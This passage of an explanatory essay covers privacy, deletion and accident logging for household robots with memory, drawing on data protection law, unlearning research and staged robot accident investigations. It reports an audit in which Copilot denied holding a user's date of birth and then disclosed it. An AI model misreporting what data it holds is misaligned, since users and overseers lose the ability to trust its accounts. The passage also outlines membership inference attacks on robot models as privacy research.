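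A 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland is closer to robot memory. Members going door to door took notes on the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances, as a memory aid for later visits. Those people didn't know about the notes. The court held that the exemption did not cover the notes. It also held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members, even without access to the notes, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

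A robot maker therefore can't escape responsibility just by never looking at the memories of its customers' robots. The comparison is limited, since the community had its own reasons for wanting the visits. A maker that chooses what its robots record and uses the results to improve its models is closer to the community, while one that sells a robot and receives no data back is more like a camera manufacturer.

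### A purpose for questions nobody has asked

Article 5 of the GDPR requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". AgiBot's LIFE keeps images partly to answer questions nobody anticipated, which looks like the opposite of a specified purpose. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's data protection regulators gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague, and answering whatever the owner may ask seems even vaguer.

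A designer could reply that a purpose can specify a kind of use without listing every question. "Helping residents find their belongings" is clear enough, even though nobody knows which belongings they will lose, because it rules out other uses. It permits "Where are my keys?" and excludes "Which evenings did my wife come home late?", although the same images may be used to answer both.

Limiting what the robot captures can't separate those two questions, so the system would also have to check the purpose of each search at retrieval. That is hard to do reliably, because a question like "Where was the blue coat on Tuesday night?" may be about the coat or the person wearing it. The same problem arises when a system writes new programs to search old images, since a program that reads door signs could, with small changes, read the letters on a hall table. The designer could require approval for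 each new kind of search, or bar searches about people, but either rule would make the memory less useful.

Training is a separate purpose. When an organisation wants to reuse data that it collected on a ground other than consent, Article 6 requires it to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and any safeguards. Most of these factors weigh against reusing the pill-box clip. It comes from a private visit, and helping one man find his pills has little to do with training other robots to grasp boxes. It also reveals health information, for which Article 9 requires a further justification, such as explicit consent. A clip cropped to the gripper and a blank box would raise far fewer objections and might be nearly as useful for training.

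### Choosing a time limit

The GDPR sets no general limit in days for keeping personal data. Data that identifies people may be kept only as long as its purpose requires, so a purpose as vague as answering any question that might come up could justify keeping every image indefinitely. Under the European Data Protection Board's more specific guidelines on video devices, the reasons for keeping footage should be stronger the longer it is kept, especially beyond 72 hours.

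Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), warned that stored recordings a user thinks of as private may be sought through a subpoena, a search warrant or a break-in. Deleting them on schedule reduces all three risks.

It also has a cost. Without the original video, AgiBot's agent could not have traced the green cup to its owner.

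Deleting parts of a memory at different times can make it more dangerous. Suppose the older man's robot deletes images after 30 days but keeps its written notes. The note "The man's heart pills are on the kitchen shelf" would survive, but the only evidence of which man it meant would be gone. A safer schedule would delete the note along with the images. Adding the neighbour's name to the note would also make clear whose pills they are, but the robot would then keep a named record of his medication. Any schedule must also allow for erasure requests and laws that require keeping certain logs.

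### Illinois and the American patchwork

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the strictest American privacy statutes, is much older and narrower than those laws. It covers identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry.

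Before collecting one of these, a private entity must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release from that person or a legal representative. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the entity, whichever comes first.

Photographs are not biometric identifiers under the act. A robot in Illinois could therefore film the neighbour without triggering the act, but computing a scan of his face to recognise him next time would trigger it. The act defines a private entity to include any individual and has no household exemption. Read literally, it might require an owner who switched on face recognition to get a signature from each guest, although the well-known cases have been against companies.

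In one of those cases, *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint on a school trip without a written release from him or his mother. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that his mother could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Damages start at $1,000 for a negligent violation. Because of this law, Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises family faces, in Illinois. The GDPR would cover far more of the data the dog collects, but would exempt much of what its owner does with that data.

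### China's proposed standard

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a proposal to develop a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the proposed standard's main privacy requirements as informed authorisation, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within time limits, and irreversible destruction of all data on a robot when it is scrapped.

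These requirements are far from being law. According to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), the ministry is asking whether to start the project, and drafting may take 18 months. The main drafters would include the robot makers AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech. AgiBot would thus help decide how soon a memory like LIFE's must be deleted. The companies know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in long deadlines.

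unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) describes the authorisation as the user's, and if the drafters adopt that reading, a visitor's agreement may not count. Reports also differ on deletion. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) describes deletion at the user's request, whereas 周 and 张 report time limits. A right to request deletion helps only people who know that a record exists, but a time limit would remove the neighbour's images even if nobody ever told him about them.

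Automatic protection in private settings is probably the hardest requirement to build. A robot can switch off its camera in any room mapped as a bathroom, but this doesn't protect someone changing in the living room. For that, it needs a detector that examines the image first. The standard could require the robot to discard the frame immediately, before anything reaches storage or a network. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times (2026), so even modest requirements would affect many machines.

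### The bargain offered with NEO

1X is asking the first customers for its NEO robot to help train their own robots. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner books a session, then gives permission by voice or phone for a 1X employee in the United States to take over the robot remotely. Lights at the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets the owner mark rooms that the robot may not enter. The owner can also end a session at any time, according to AI News.

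Asking for consent before each session is much better than asking once at purchase. But only the owner is asked. 1X's own example of a suitable job is preparing a dinner for guests, and a guest who arrives early may not know what the coloured lights mean. Blurring hides faces but not letters left on the table, as smartmania.cz points out, and it doesn't mask voices, which the operator can hear, according to BGR. Closing off a room, such as the bathroom, gives firmer protection, but then NEO can't clean it.

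The sessions also improve the AI model behind NEO. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, calls this a kind of social contract, in which early buyers supply the data the company needs to improve the robot. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, he argues that a robot must see many different homes to become capable. This need for variety makes the data harder to anonymise, because the details that distinguish one home from another are useful for training but can also identify the people who live there.

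Owners can refuse to let 1X use their data for improvement, and the company promises NEO will still work. It also says it doesn't build profiles of users or sell the data. Because sharing continues unless the owner objects, it would not count as consent under the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative act. If 1X sells NEO in Europe, it will need to ask first or rely on another ground, such as legitimate interests. When TechRadar polled its WhatsApp followers about the idea, 340 of 870 called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 48 were happy to let NEO train in their homes. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is only a rough indication of opinion.

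1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) contains none of the promises about the robot. The version of 27 October 2025 covers website visitors, customers' contact and payment details, and job applicants. It doesn't mention NEO's cameras, its microphones, the remote operators or guests, and it mentions children only as possible users of the website. It gives criteria for how long data is kept rather than fixed periods, and these include the company's "business interest in keeping such information". Yet under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), dated one day later, anyone who orders a NEO declares that they have read and consent to this policy.

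Buyers must also accept Terms of Sale, which 1X presents at the time of purchase and which may contain more about the robot. They can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy. But the document they accepted first gave no retention period for video of their homes.

There is little experience from customers' homes to check the promises against. In *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, 1X reported 10,000 pre-orders in five days, said that its own staff were getting priority for the first robots, and promised to start customer deliveries in 2026. smartmania.cz later expected some American customers to receive their robots before the end of the year, and buyers in other countries from 2027.

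### People who film their own chores

Robot developers can also buy household data. Data companies hire people to wear a camera while they fold laundry or wash dishes, then supply the video to robot makers. These workers are paid to record their homes, whereas NEO customers pay for the robot and supply data as well. Because filming is the whole job, its purpose is clear, and the worker can tidy up first, choose when to record and switch the camera off.

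Researchers can also protect other people by limiting what participants film. For *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen et al., 2018), 32 people filmed themselves in their home kitchens. The team asked them to film alone and to remove portraits and mirrors. A household could hardly keep up these precautions every day for as long as it owns a robot.

Paying people to be recorded doesn't resolve every problem with consent. Someone who needs the money may agree to things they would otherwise refuse, and a flatmate who walks into the shot hasn't been paid. The Roomba case suggests that a fair contract should also name everyone who will see the images.

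### Keeping the data on the robot

Makers often answer privacy worries by processing data on the machine. 1X has given NEO a computer powerful enough to perceive and decide "without heavy cloud computing". If images never leave the house, some large risks are removed: labellers can't pass the images around, a fault like the Romo's can't expose live feeds, and a court can't order the maker to hand over recordings it doesn't have.

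However, "on-device" may describe only part of what a robot does. According to AI News, NEO sends limited sensor data to 1X's servers for some requests, and the company says the data isn't stored there. The home robot Astro analyses its sensor inputs on board, but Amazon stores the resulting map in its cloud and uses it to improve its services. The map contains no pictures or video, but it can show how many rooms a home has and how they connect. Buyers therefore need to know which derived data leaves the robot and how long it is kept.

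As with the Familiar, local storage does not protect people in the house from one another, and the law may help a visitor less in this case. If no data reaches the maker, the owner may be the only person deciding how to use the record, and the household exemption covers much of what an owner does at home. The neighbour would be well protected from the company but would have few data protection rights against his friend.

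If a robot stores all its data on board, the data goes with it when it is stolen or sold second-hand. China's proposal would require the data to be irreversibly destroyed when a robot is scrapped, but many robots will probably change hands long before that.

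## What deletion means once a recording has been summarised or learned from

Suppose the neighbour finds out about the robot's images and asks the older man and the maker to delete them. Both may agree and press delete, yet leave much of the information behind, because "delete" can mean at least four different operations.

Hiding removes an item from the user's view, or makes the system less likely to retrieve it, but the item stays in storage. Source deletion removes the original file. Lineage deletion also removes whatever the system derived from that file, such as captions and summaries. Influence removal goes furthest, since the system must then behave as if it had never had the data. For a trained model, this requires changing the model itself, which is called unlearning.

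Much of what designers call forgetting makes a record harder to find without deleting it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, the dominant method is to lower a record's ranking as it ages, so the right question can still bring it up. Other systems keep old records on purpose. *ECHO* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics company's memory system that never overwrites its source records and gives outdated statements a status such as "superseded" or "revoked". This helps engineers trace a wrong answer back to its origin. But marking the note about the heart pills as revoked would only stop the robot from using it, and the note and the images it was based on would still exist.

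### Where the neighbour's pills end up

By the time the neighbour complains, his visit may exist in eight forms, and hiding the clip removes none of them. The table assumes the maker sent the clip to an outside company for labelling and then trained on it.

| Copy | What it holds | Deletion that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | His face, his voice, the box, the time | Source deletion |
| Two kept images | His face and the box | Lineage deletion, because the system saved them as separate files |
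| Caption | "The man's heart pills are on the kitchen shelf" | Lineage deletion |
| Summary of the day | A visit, and pills in the kitchen | Lineage deletion, followed by a rewrite from the remaining clips |
| Search index | Embeddings of the caption and images | Lineage deletion, if it includes the index |
| Backup | Last night's copy of everything above | Lineage deletion, if it extends to backups |
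| Labelling company's training set | The clip and its labels | Lineage deletion, if the maker passes on the request and the company complies |
| Weights | A very small change | Influence removal |

The search index stores text as lists of numbers called embeddings, from which software can reconstruct much of the original. Ordinary databases also keep deleted rows in unused space until new data overwrites them. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found in *Forget the Lineage* that when a user deletes a memory from version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely available memory layer for agents, the software writes the old text into a history table.

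The robot's log has entries about the box too, and an investigator may have good reasons to want those kept.

### What survives when only the source goes

Two experiments with software agents measured how much information remains after its source is deleted. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in conversation histories, which their system stored as raw text, lists of key facts or one-sentence summaries. They then deleted the codes in several ways and questioned the agent to try to recover them.

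When the system stored only raw text, deleting that text cut recovery of the codes with the model Gemma 3 12B from 79% to zero. When it stored key facts, deleting the raw text did not reduce recovery. With Gemma, 21% of the codes were recoverable with or without deletion. With GPT-4o-mini, 22% were recoverable after deletion and 20% without it. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the code from every layer, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction mark each reduced recovery to zero.

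The deletion test used only 50 conversation histories, and the residue of about 20% probably understates the problem for ordinary facts. The key-fact lists had already dropped most of the codes, since a random string is of little use in a summary, while a detail such as "heart pills" is useful and so more likely to be kept. Summarising therefore reduces what a stranger can extract before deletion, but makes the facts it keeps harder to delete.

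*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control by testing two matched versions of each agent. One received a secret, summarised its records and then lost the original record, while the other never received the secret. A single direct question recovered the secret from the first version in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. The summary was just the old records joined together, so the secret was certain to survive in it, and the test measured how readily the model, Qwen2.5-7B, revealed it.

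In their second experiment, the complete secret no longer appeared anywhere, but its parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to delete information by searching for a phrase. A household robot could similarly link a box of heart pills to a neighbour if one note recorded that the neighbour visited on Tuesday and another that the pills appeared on the shelf that afternoon, even though neither note identified the pills' owner.

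Saleh and colleagues recovered nothing from the deleted record after they removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on it. Their test system perfectly tracked which sources each summary came from, which a real product may not do.

### Deleting everything derived

Ameur and colleagues found a way to delete the derived copies without having to locate them. Their system encrypts every memory, and the key to a derived memory depends on the keys of everything the model was reading when it wrote that memory. For a memory $d$ written from parents $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the key is

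$$k_d=\mathrm{KDF}\big(k_{p_1},\dots,k_{p_m},F(S,t_d)\big)$$

KDF is a one-way function that turns its inputs into a key, $t_d$ is the memory's label, and $F(S,t_d)$ is a value that the system can compute for each label from a master secret $S$. The key to an original message is its value of $F$. To delete a message, the system alters $S$ so that it can never again compute that value. It then loses the keys to the message and to every caption, summary and profile entry derived from it. Old copies in a backup remain but are unreadable, provided the backup does not also contain the earlier $S$.

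The linked keys were tested on ten long text conversations containing 71 secrets to be forgotten, with an attacker who held every file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the secrets. Giving each item an independent key and destroying only the key to the original message still left 67 recoverable. With the linked keys, the attacker recovered none.

The method also deletes a lot of material that nobody asked to remove. If a derived memory drew on $f$ inputs, and users delete a random fraction $p$ of all inputs, the memory survives with probability of about $(1-p)^f$. At $p=1\%$, a memory written from four inputs has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for one written from a hundred. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from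 four turns at a time.

A robot that writes one summary a day from a hundred clips could therefore lose the older man's own information, such as where he left his tablets, because his neighbour asked it to delete a visit. The system can rewrite the summary from the remaining clips, but it must run the model again for each affected session.

*Stashbird* (2026) describes a design that deletes less. It keeps a stored relationship as long as at least one other episode supports it, and it withdraws affected summaries from search until it has rewritten them. This depends on the system having correctly recorded which episode supports which statement. Neither design removes a fact that the robot also learned from another recording. If the box was still on the shelf in Wednesday's images, deleting Tuesday's visit leaves the box in the robot's memory.

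### Five commercial assistants after deletion

The experiments so far used systems that the researchers had built or could inspect. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested products as customers get them, auditing ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. All five are software assistants, so none of the results comes from a robot.

The audit used two invented people with 83 personal attributes, from passport numbers to health conditions and alcohol use. Their details were unusual, so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. A program posed as these people in conversations with each assistant, and later questioned the assistant about them. In some conversations the invented users mentioned their details while asking for help with an ordinary task. In others they pasted text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this". The audit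 took about 3,800 sessions.

With the chat history deleted and saved memory left on, the assistants kept between 31% (Claude) and 81% (ChatGPT) of the attributes from ordinary conversations. Cues in pasted text raised Copilot's share from 40% to 65%, although the users had asked only for help with the text.

In the paper's results tables, the assistants' memory pages displayed on average about 21% of the 83 attributes after ordinary conversations, while direct questions about each attribute recovered about 42%. Users could therefore see roughly half of what the questions recovered. These results support neither of the paper's two wordings of its 20% transparency figure, one of which could mean that users see a fifth of what an assistant has stored and the other that they see a fifth less than the total. The average gap between pages and questions was 21.2 percentage points after ordinary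 conversations and 25.5 points with the pasted cues, but it differed widely between assistants. After ordinary conversations, Claude had no gap and ChatGPT had one of 31 points, while Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes.

The team then deleted the chat history and the saved memories, waited 48 hours because providers say deletion can take time, and asked again. The table gives the percentage of replies that still disclosed the true value.

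| Assistant | Direct questions, ordinary conversations | Direct questions, pasted cues | Average, including indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% | 15.4% |

All five assistants leaked something, including details of mental health, drug use and sexual orientation, but the differences between them matter more. While saved memory was still on, direct questions after ordinary conversations had succeeded 35.0% of the time with ChatGPT and 10.1% of the time with Claude. Deletion therefore removed most of what Claude would disclose but only about a quarter of what ChatGPT would. Copilot's results are strange, because the same controls seem to have barely changed its rate after ordinary conversations, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but to have cut it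 from 33.3% to 1.9% after those with pasted cues.

The audit can't show where the leaked information came from. An overlooked summary, a hidden profile and a deletion that takes longer than 48 hours would look the same from outside. The audit also covered only two invented people on free accounts. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out for a relationship status than for a passport number, but ChatGPT's rates are too high for them to be a likely explanation.

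An assistant's denial that it holds a piece of information is also poor evidence that it has deleted it. Copilot said it did not have one invented user's date of birth, then disclosed the date in reply to a less direct prompt. Users also cannot delete copies that an assistant has already sent to other people. When the team had Gemini send emails with its memory on, 59 of the 83 attributes reached outside recipients at least once.

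ChatGPT also saves much that its users never asked it to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from real users who donated their data. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. These users could at least open a settings page, which the neighbour cannot do on his friend's robot.

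### Removing a clip's influence from a model

Deleting the clip from the training set does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. The exact remedy is to train the model again from scratch without the clip. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset and $D_f$ the part to forget. An unlearning method $U$ is exact if

$$U\big(A(D),D,D_f\big)\ \overset{d}{=}\ A(D\setminus D_f)$$

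where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data produce different weights.

Retraining meets this standard by definition, but it takes a full training run each time. Developers can reduce the computation by training separate parts of a system on separate slices of the data, then retraining only the parts that used the deleted item, but they have to set this up before training begins. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the UK's data protection regulator accepts that erasing data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

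Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. In simplified form, many of them look for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Each $L$ is the model's error on a set of examples. The method keeps this error low on the examples to retain and raises it on the examples to forget, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) adapted this approach to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. An unwanted association in such a model may lie in the layers that process images, in those that choose actions, or in the connection between them, so editing only one part can leave the association intact. They tested several methods on recordings from real robots. Raising the model's error on the unwanted examples scored 93 for forgetting,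 but the model succeeded at only 40% of its tasks afterwards. Their method, which edits selected layers in stages, got the same forgetting score, and the model succeeded at 78% of its tasks.

The paper describes the method as approximate and says it does not provide certified erasure. The method targets whole behaviours or concepts, such as a tendency to grasp the red cup when asked for the blue one. The results don't show that it can remove everything a model learned from one man's visit, which is a different task.

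### Checking that a model has forgotten

The most direct way to check whether a model has been successfully edited to forget data is to compare it with one retrained without that data, but a company that could afford to retrain would have no need to edit. Most checks therefore prompt the edited model and look for traces of the deleted data. If they find none, the prompts may have been the wrong ones, or the scoring may have missed the traces. Saleh and colleagues found replies that contained the correct secret but were counted as failed attempts to extract it because they were in the wrong format. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also sometimes restore what unlearning had suppressed, which is a particular concern for robots with small on-board computers.

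Another approach, called membership inference, tests whether a particular recording was in the training data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained robot models on half of a set of simulated demonstrations and held back the other half. They then showed the models situations from both halves and looked only at the actions the models produced. The actions tended to be smoother and closer to the demonstrated ones when the situations came from the training half.

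Each test's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example looks more familiar than a randomly chosen example from outside. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For single steps, a test based on errors in the actions of one model, OpenVLA, scored 0.92. For complete demonstrations, a test based on the smoothness of the movements scored 0.999. An outsider who can show the robot the right scenes and watch it move may therefore be able to tell whether a recording was in its training set.

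The test could expose somebody, for example by confirming that a robot trained in a particular clinic. It could also help the neighbour prove that the maker had trained on the recording of his visit or had failed to remove it. But the test needs the recording, so if everyone has deleted the clip, as he asked, nobody can use the test to check whether the recording's influence has been removed from the model.

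### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. The neighbour's claim would be against the maker, because the household exemption probably covers his friend. He never gave consent, so he can't withdraw it, but he could argue that the maker no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that he has successfully objected to its use.

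The right has five exceptions, covering freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. If the older man had taken the wrong pills and fallen ill, the maker might be entitled to keep the images for a lawsuit. Where the right applies, Article 19 requires the maker to report the erasure to anyone it gave the data to, such as the labelling company, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

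Organisations often struggle to delete personal data from systems far simpler than a robot's memory. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on an investigation by 32 European data protection authorities, which drew answers from 764 organisations. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for the next backup to overwrite the old one. The Board accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, but an organisation that leaves one alone should keep a record of who requested erasure and apply those requests again if it restores the data.

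Many organisations also anonymise data instead of deleting it, and some do this badly, by masking only part of a record or replacing a name with a code. Blurring only the neighbour's face would also fail to anonymise a recording. In February 2026 the EDPB was still working on guidelines about what counts as anonymous.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If the weights contain personal data about the neighbour, he can invoke the right to erasure against the model. If they don't, the GDPR does not apply to the weights, and deleting the clip from the training set would be enough.

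Regulators have disagreed about whether AI models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that large language models do not, so people's rights over their data do not extend to the model. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* contrasts this with the view the EDPB took that December.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that somebody could extract data about the people in its training set and that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. This assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge each case separately, and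 they may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use.

Under this approach a robot maker has to show evidence, such as the results of attempts to extract data, and can't simply point out that weights are just numbers. The opinion leaves authorities a lot of discretion, though, and doesn't explain how to erase one person's data from a model that fails the test.

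### A fact blended into millions of examples

A maker could tell the neighbour that his clip was one of millions, that it changed each weight by a minute amount, and that every other clip changed the same weights. The maker could then argue that the trained weights are no longer about him, because nobody could identify his visit in them.

This argument is right for much of what a robot learns. If thousands of clips taught a model that pill boxes are light and often stand on shelves, that knowledge is not about the neighbour, even though his box contributed to it. There is also technical evidence for the argument. Peng and colleagues explain that membership inference is difficult against large language models because developers train them on huge datasets with few passes over each example.

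But a model trained on many examples can still retain individual ones. Researchers cited by the EDPB have extracted personal data from some trained models. Models tend to retain examples that are repeated often or are very unusual. The maker's argument also fits robot models poorly, because developers often fine-tune them with many passes over small sets of demonstrations. Peng and colleagues trained the models they tested this way, although their attack only recognised recordings that the attacker already had.

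Differential privacy, a mathematical standard from 2006, gives the maker's argument a form that can be checked. A training procedure $M$ meets it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, training is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without the neighbour's clip, so nobody can learn much about the clip from the model. Developers achieve this by limiting the effect of each example during training and adding random noise, which usually makes the model perform somewhat worse.

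The guarantee weakens for someone who appears often. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 for one clip, including that clip can change the probability of any outcome by about 5%. For a hundred clips of the same man, $\varepsilon$ rises to 5, and the probability can change by a factor of up to $e^5$, or about 148. A maker could set the limit for each person instead of each clip, but only by working out which clips show the same person. The images and the note are a much greater threat than the weights to a neighbour who came once. If a neighbour has visited every day for two years, the maker would need better evidence than the size of its dataset to show that the weights reveal little about them.

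## Logs as evidence after an accident or a dispute

Suppose the older man swallows one of his neighbour's heart pills and collapses. His family want to know why the robot handed him that box, so the images of the neighbour's visit are now evidence. If the maker and the older man had already agreed to the neighbour's request to delete the images, they may be gone.

### Three questions for one log

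A log can help show what happened, why the machine did it, and who could have prevented it. It is usually best at showing what happened. Time-stamped entries could establish that the man asked for his pills at 9:14, and that the robot drove to the kitchen, gripped a box and gave it to him.

An entry reading "box grasped" doesn't explain why the robot chose that box, because it contains neither the information nor the software behind the choice. To work out who could have prevented the mistake, investigators need to establish what people knew and could have changed, including whether the maker had tested its robot on ambiguous notes and whether another customer had complained. Most of that evidence is in test reports, emails and contracts.

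*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) takes its approach from aviation, where investigators ask what happened, why, and how to stop it happening again. The investigators keep this work separate from assigning blame so that witnesses will speak openly. The information they collect after a major air accident may not be used to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. A family suing a robot maker would need much of the same data, but to show that the maker was to blame.

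### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor readings and their internal status. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* goes further, calling for the law to require the device in all robots and some other AI systems.

The idea became a draft technical standard in Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It covers robots designed to interact with people. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest. The draft specifies these fields:

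| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| The robot | Name, manufacturer, name and contact details of a responsible person, name and version of the recorder; optionally the robot's version number, serial number and operator |
| The stored data | Number of records, next position to write to, dates and times of the oldest and newest records |
| Movement and power | Value demanded of each motor or other actuator, value it actually reached, battery level |
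| Sensors | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer, temperature, sound clips, camera frames |
| Exchanges and decisions | Text commands, text replies, a code for each decision with an optional reason |
| Other | The robot's own clock time, WiFi status and signal strength, fields that the manufacturer defines |

Every record also has a date, a time, its length and a checksum, which is a short number computed from the contents to reveal errors. The robot's clock time is the only compulsory operational field, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and record almost nothing useful.

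The suggested timing is also coarse. By default, the draft calls for recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. A robot's hand moving at half a metre a second travels a metre between two motor records, which is enough to hit somebody and withdraw. These intervals are better suited to investigating a wrong turn by a slow robot than a collision with a person.

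The draft also lists the recorder as a way for a robot to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" A footnote acknowledges that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data flow only one way. The robot would also be using the log as a memory.

### The staged accidents

A British project called RoboTIPS tested the black box by staging robot accidents with volunteers and asking investigators who had not seen them to work out what had happened. In the first scenario, an elderly person falls at home and a care robot fails to call for help. In an April 2022 pilot with a Pepper humanoid, described in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022), two investigators inspected the scene, examined the log and interviewed people playing the injured man, his neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. They correctly identified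 the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was not always reliable. Investigators in the full version that July also succeeded, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

The project did not publish those findings in detail, but the 2020 framework describes a fictional investigation of the same scenario. The log has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera data were faulty, and that it had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection. A log can show that a sensor failed without indicating why, and in this case the probable reason came from an interview with the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week.

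The team staged only the investigation for the second scenario, in June 2023. In the scenario, a girl had become attached to a robot dog whose behaviour changed after a software virus infected it. The investigators identified the cause of the misbehaviour from the log and the interviews.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the best documented test. In February 2024, a volunteer played a warehouse worker called Paul, who wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. In the scenario, Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went on working alone against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. The frame's recorder stored twelve values a second. Half came from the sensors that detect the wearer's muscle signals and the commands based on those signals, and half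 covered the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

Paul said the frame had stopped responding, but his manager blamed Paul's temper. The log showed every value dropping to zero when the box fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the frame had lost power. The organisers had in fact cut the power. Without the log, the investigators might well have believed the manager, because Paul had just been in a fight and had ignored instructions.

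The log was much less useful for the scuffle. Mike said Paul had used the frame's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul's account, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from capturing the muscle signals. The investigators could not decide whether Mike had been pushed or had tripped.

The paper calls the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of a power loss. But it also recommends adding a regular "powered up and working" entry, because a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The recommendation is right, and it weakens the claim that the zeros are unambiguous. The power-loss finding is convincing because the zeros agreed with Paul's story and with the paramedic's trouble moving his arm in the stiffened frame.

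Afterwards, the investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also warned against relying on it too early, since a log that records only part of what happened can be persuasive and misleading.

In all these tests, the people who proposed the recorder also designed the accidents, and no second team investigated without the log. The tests therefore show that investigators can use such data, but not how much more often they reach the right answer with it. The tests also left out the hardest kind of machine to investigate, because the Pepper followed a predefined programme and no scenario depended on something a robot had remembered from months before.

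### Replaying the pill-box decision

An action by a robot with a learned model and a memory depends on more than what its sensors detected at the time. In simplified form,

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(o_t,c_t,u_t),\qquad c_t=R(M_t,o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action and $o_t$ the request and current observations. $M_t$ is the whole memory at time $t$, $R$ the retrieval procedure, and $c_t$ the few items $R$ selected. $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi$ the software that runs the model, and $u_t$ the random numbers many models use to choose their output.

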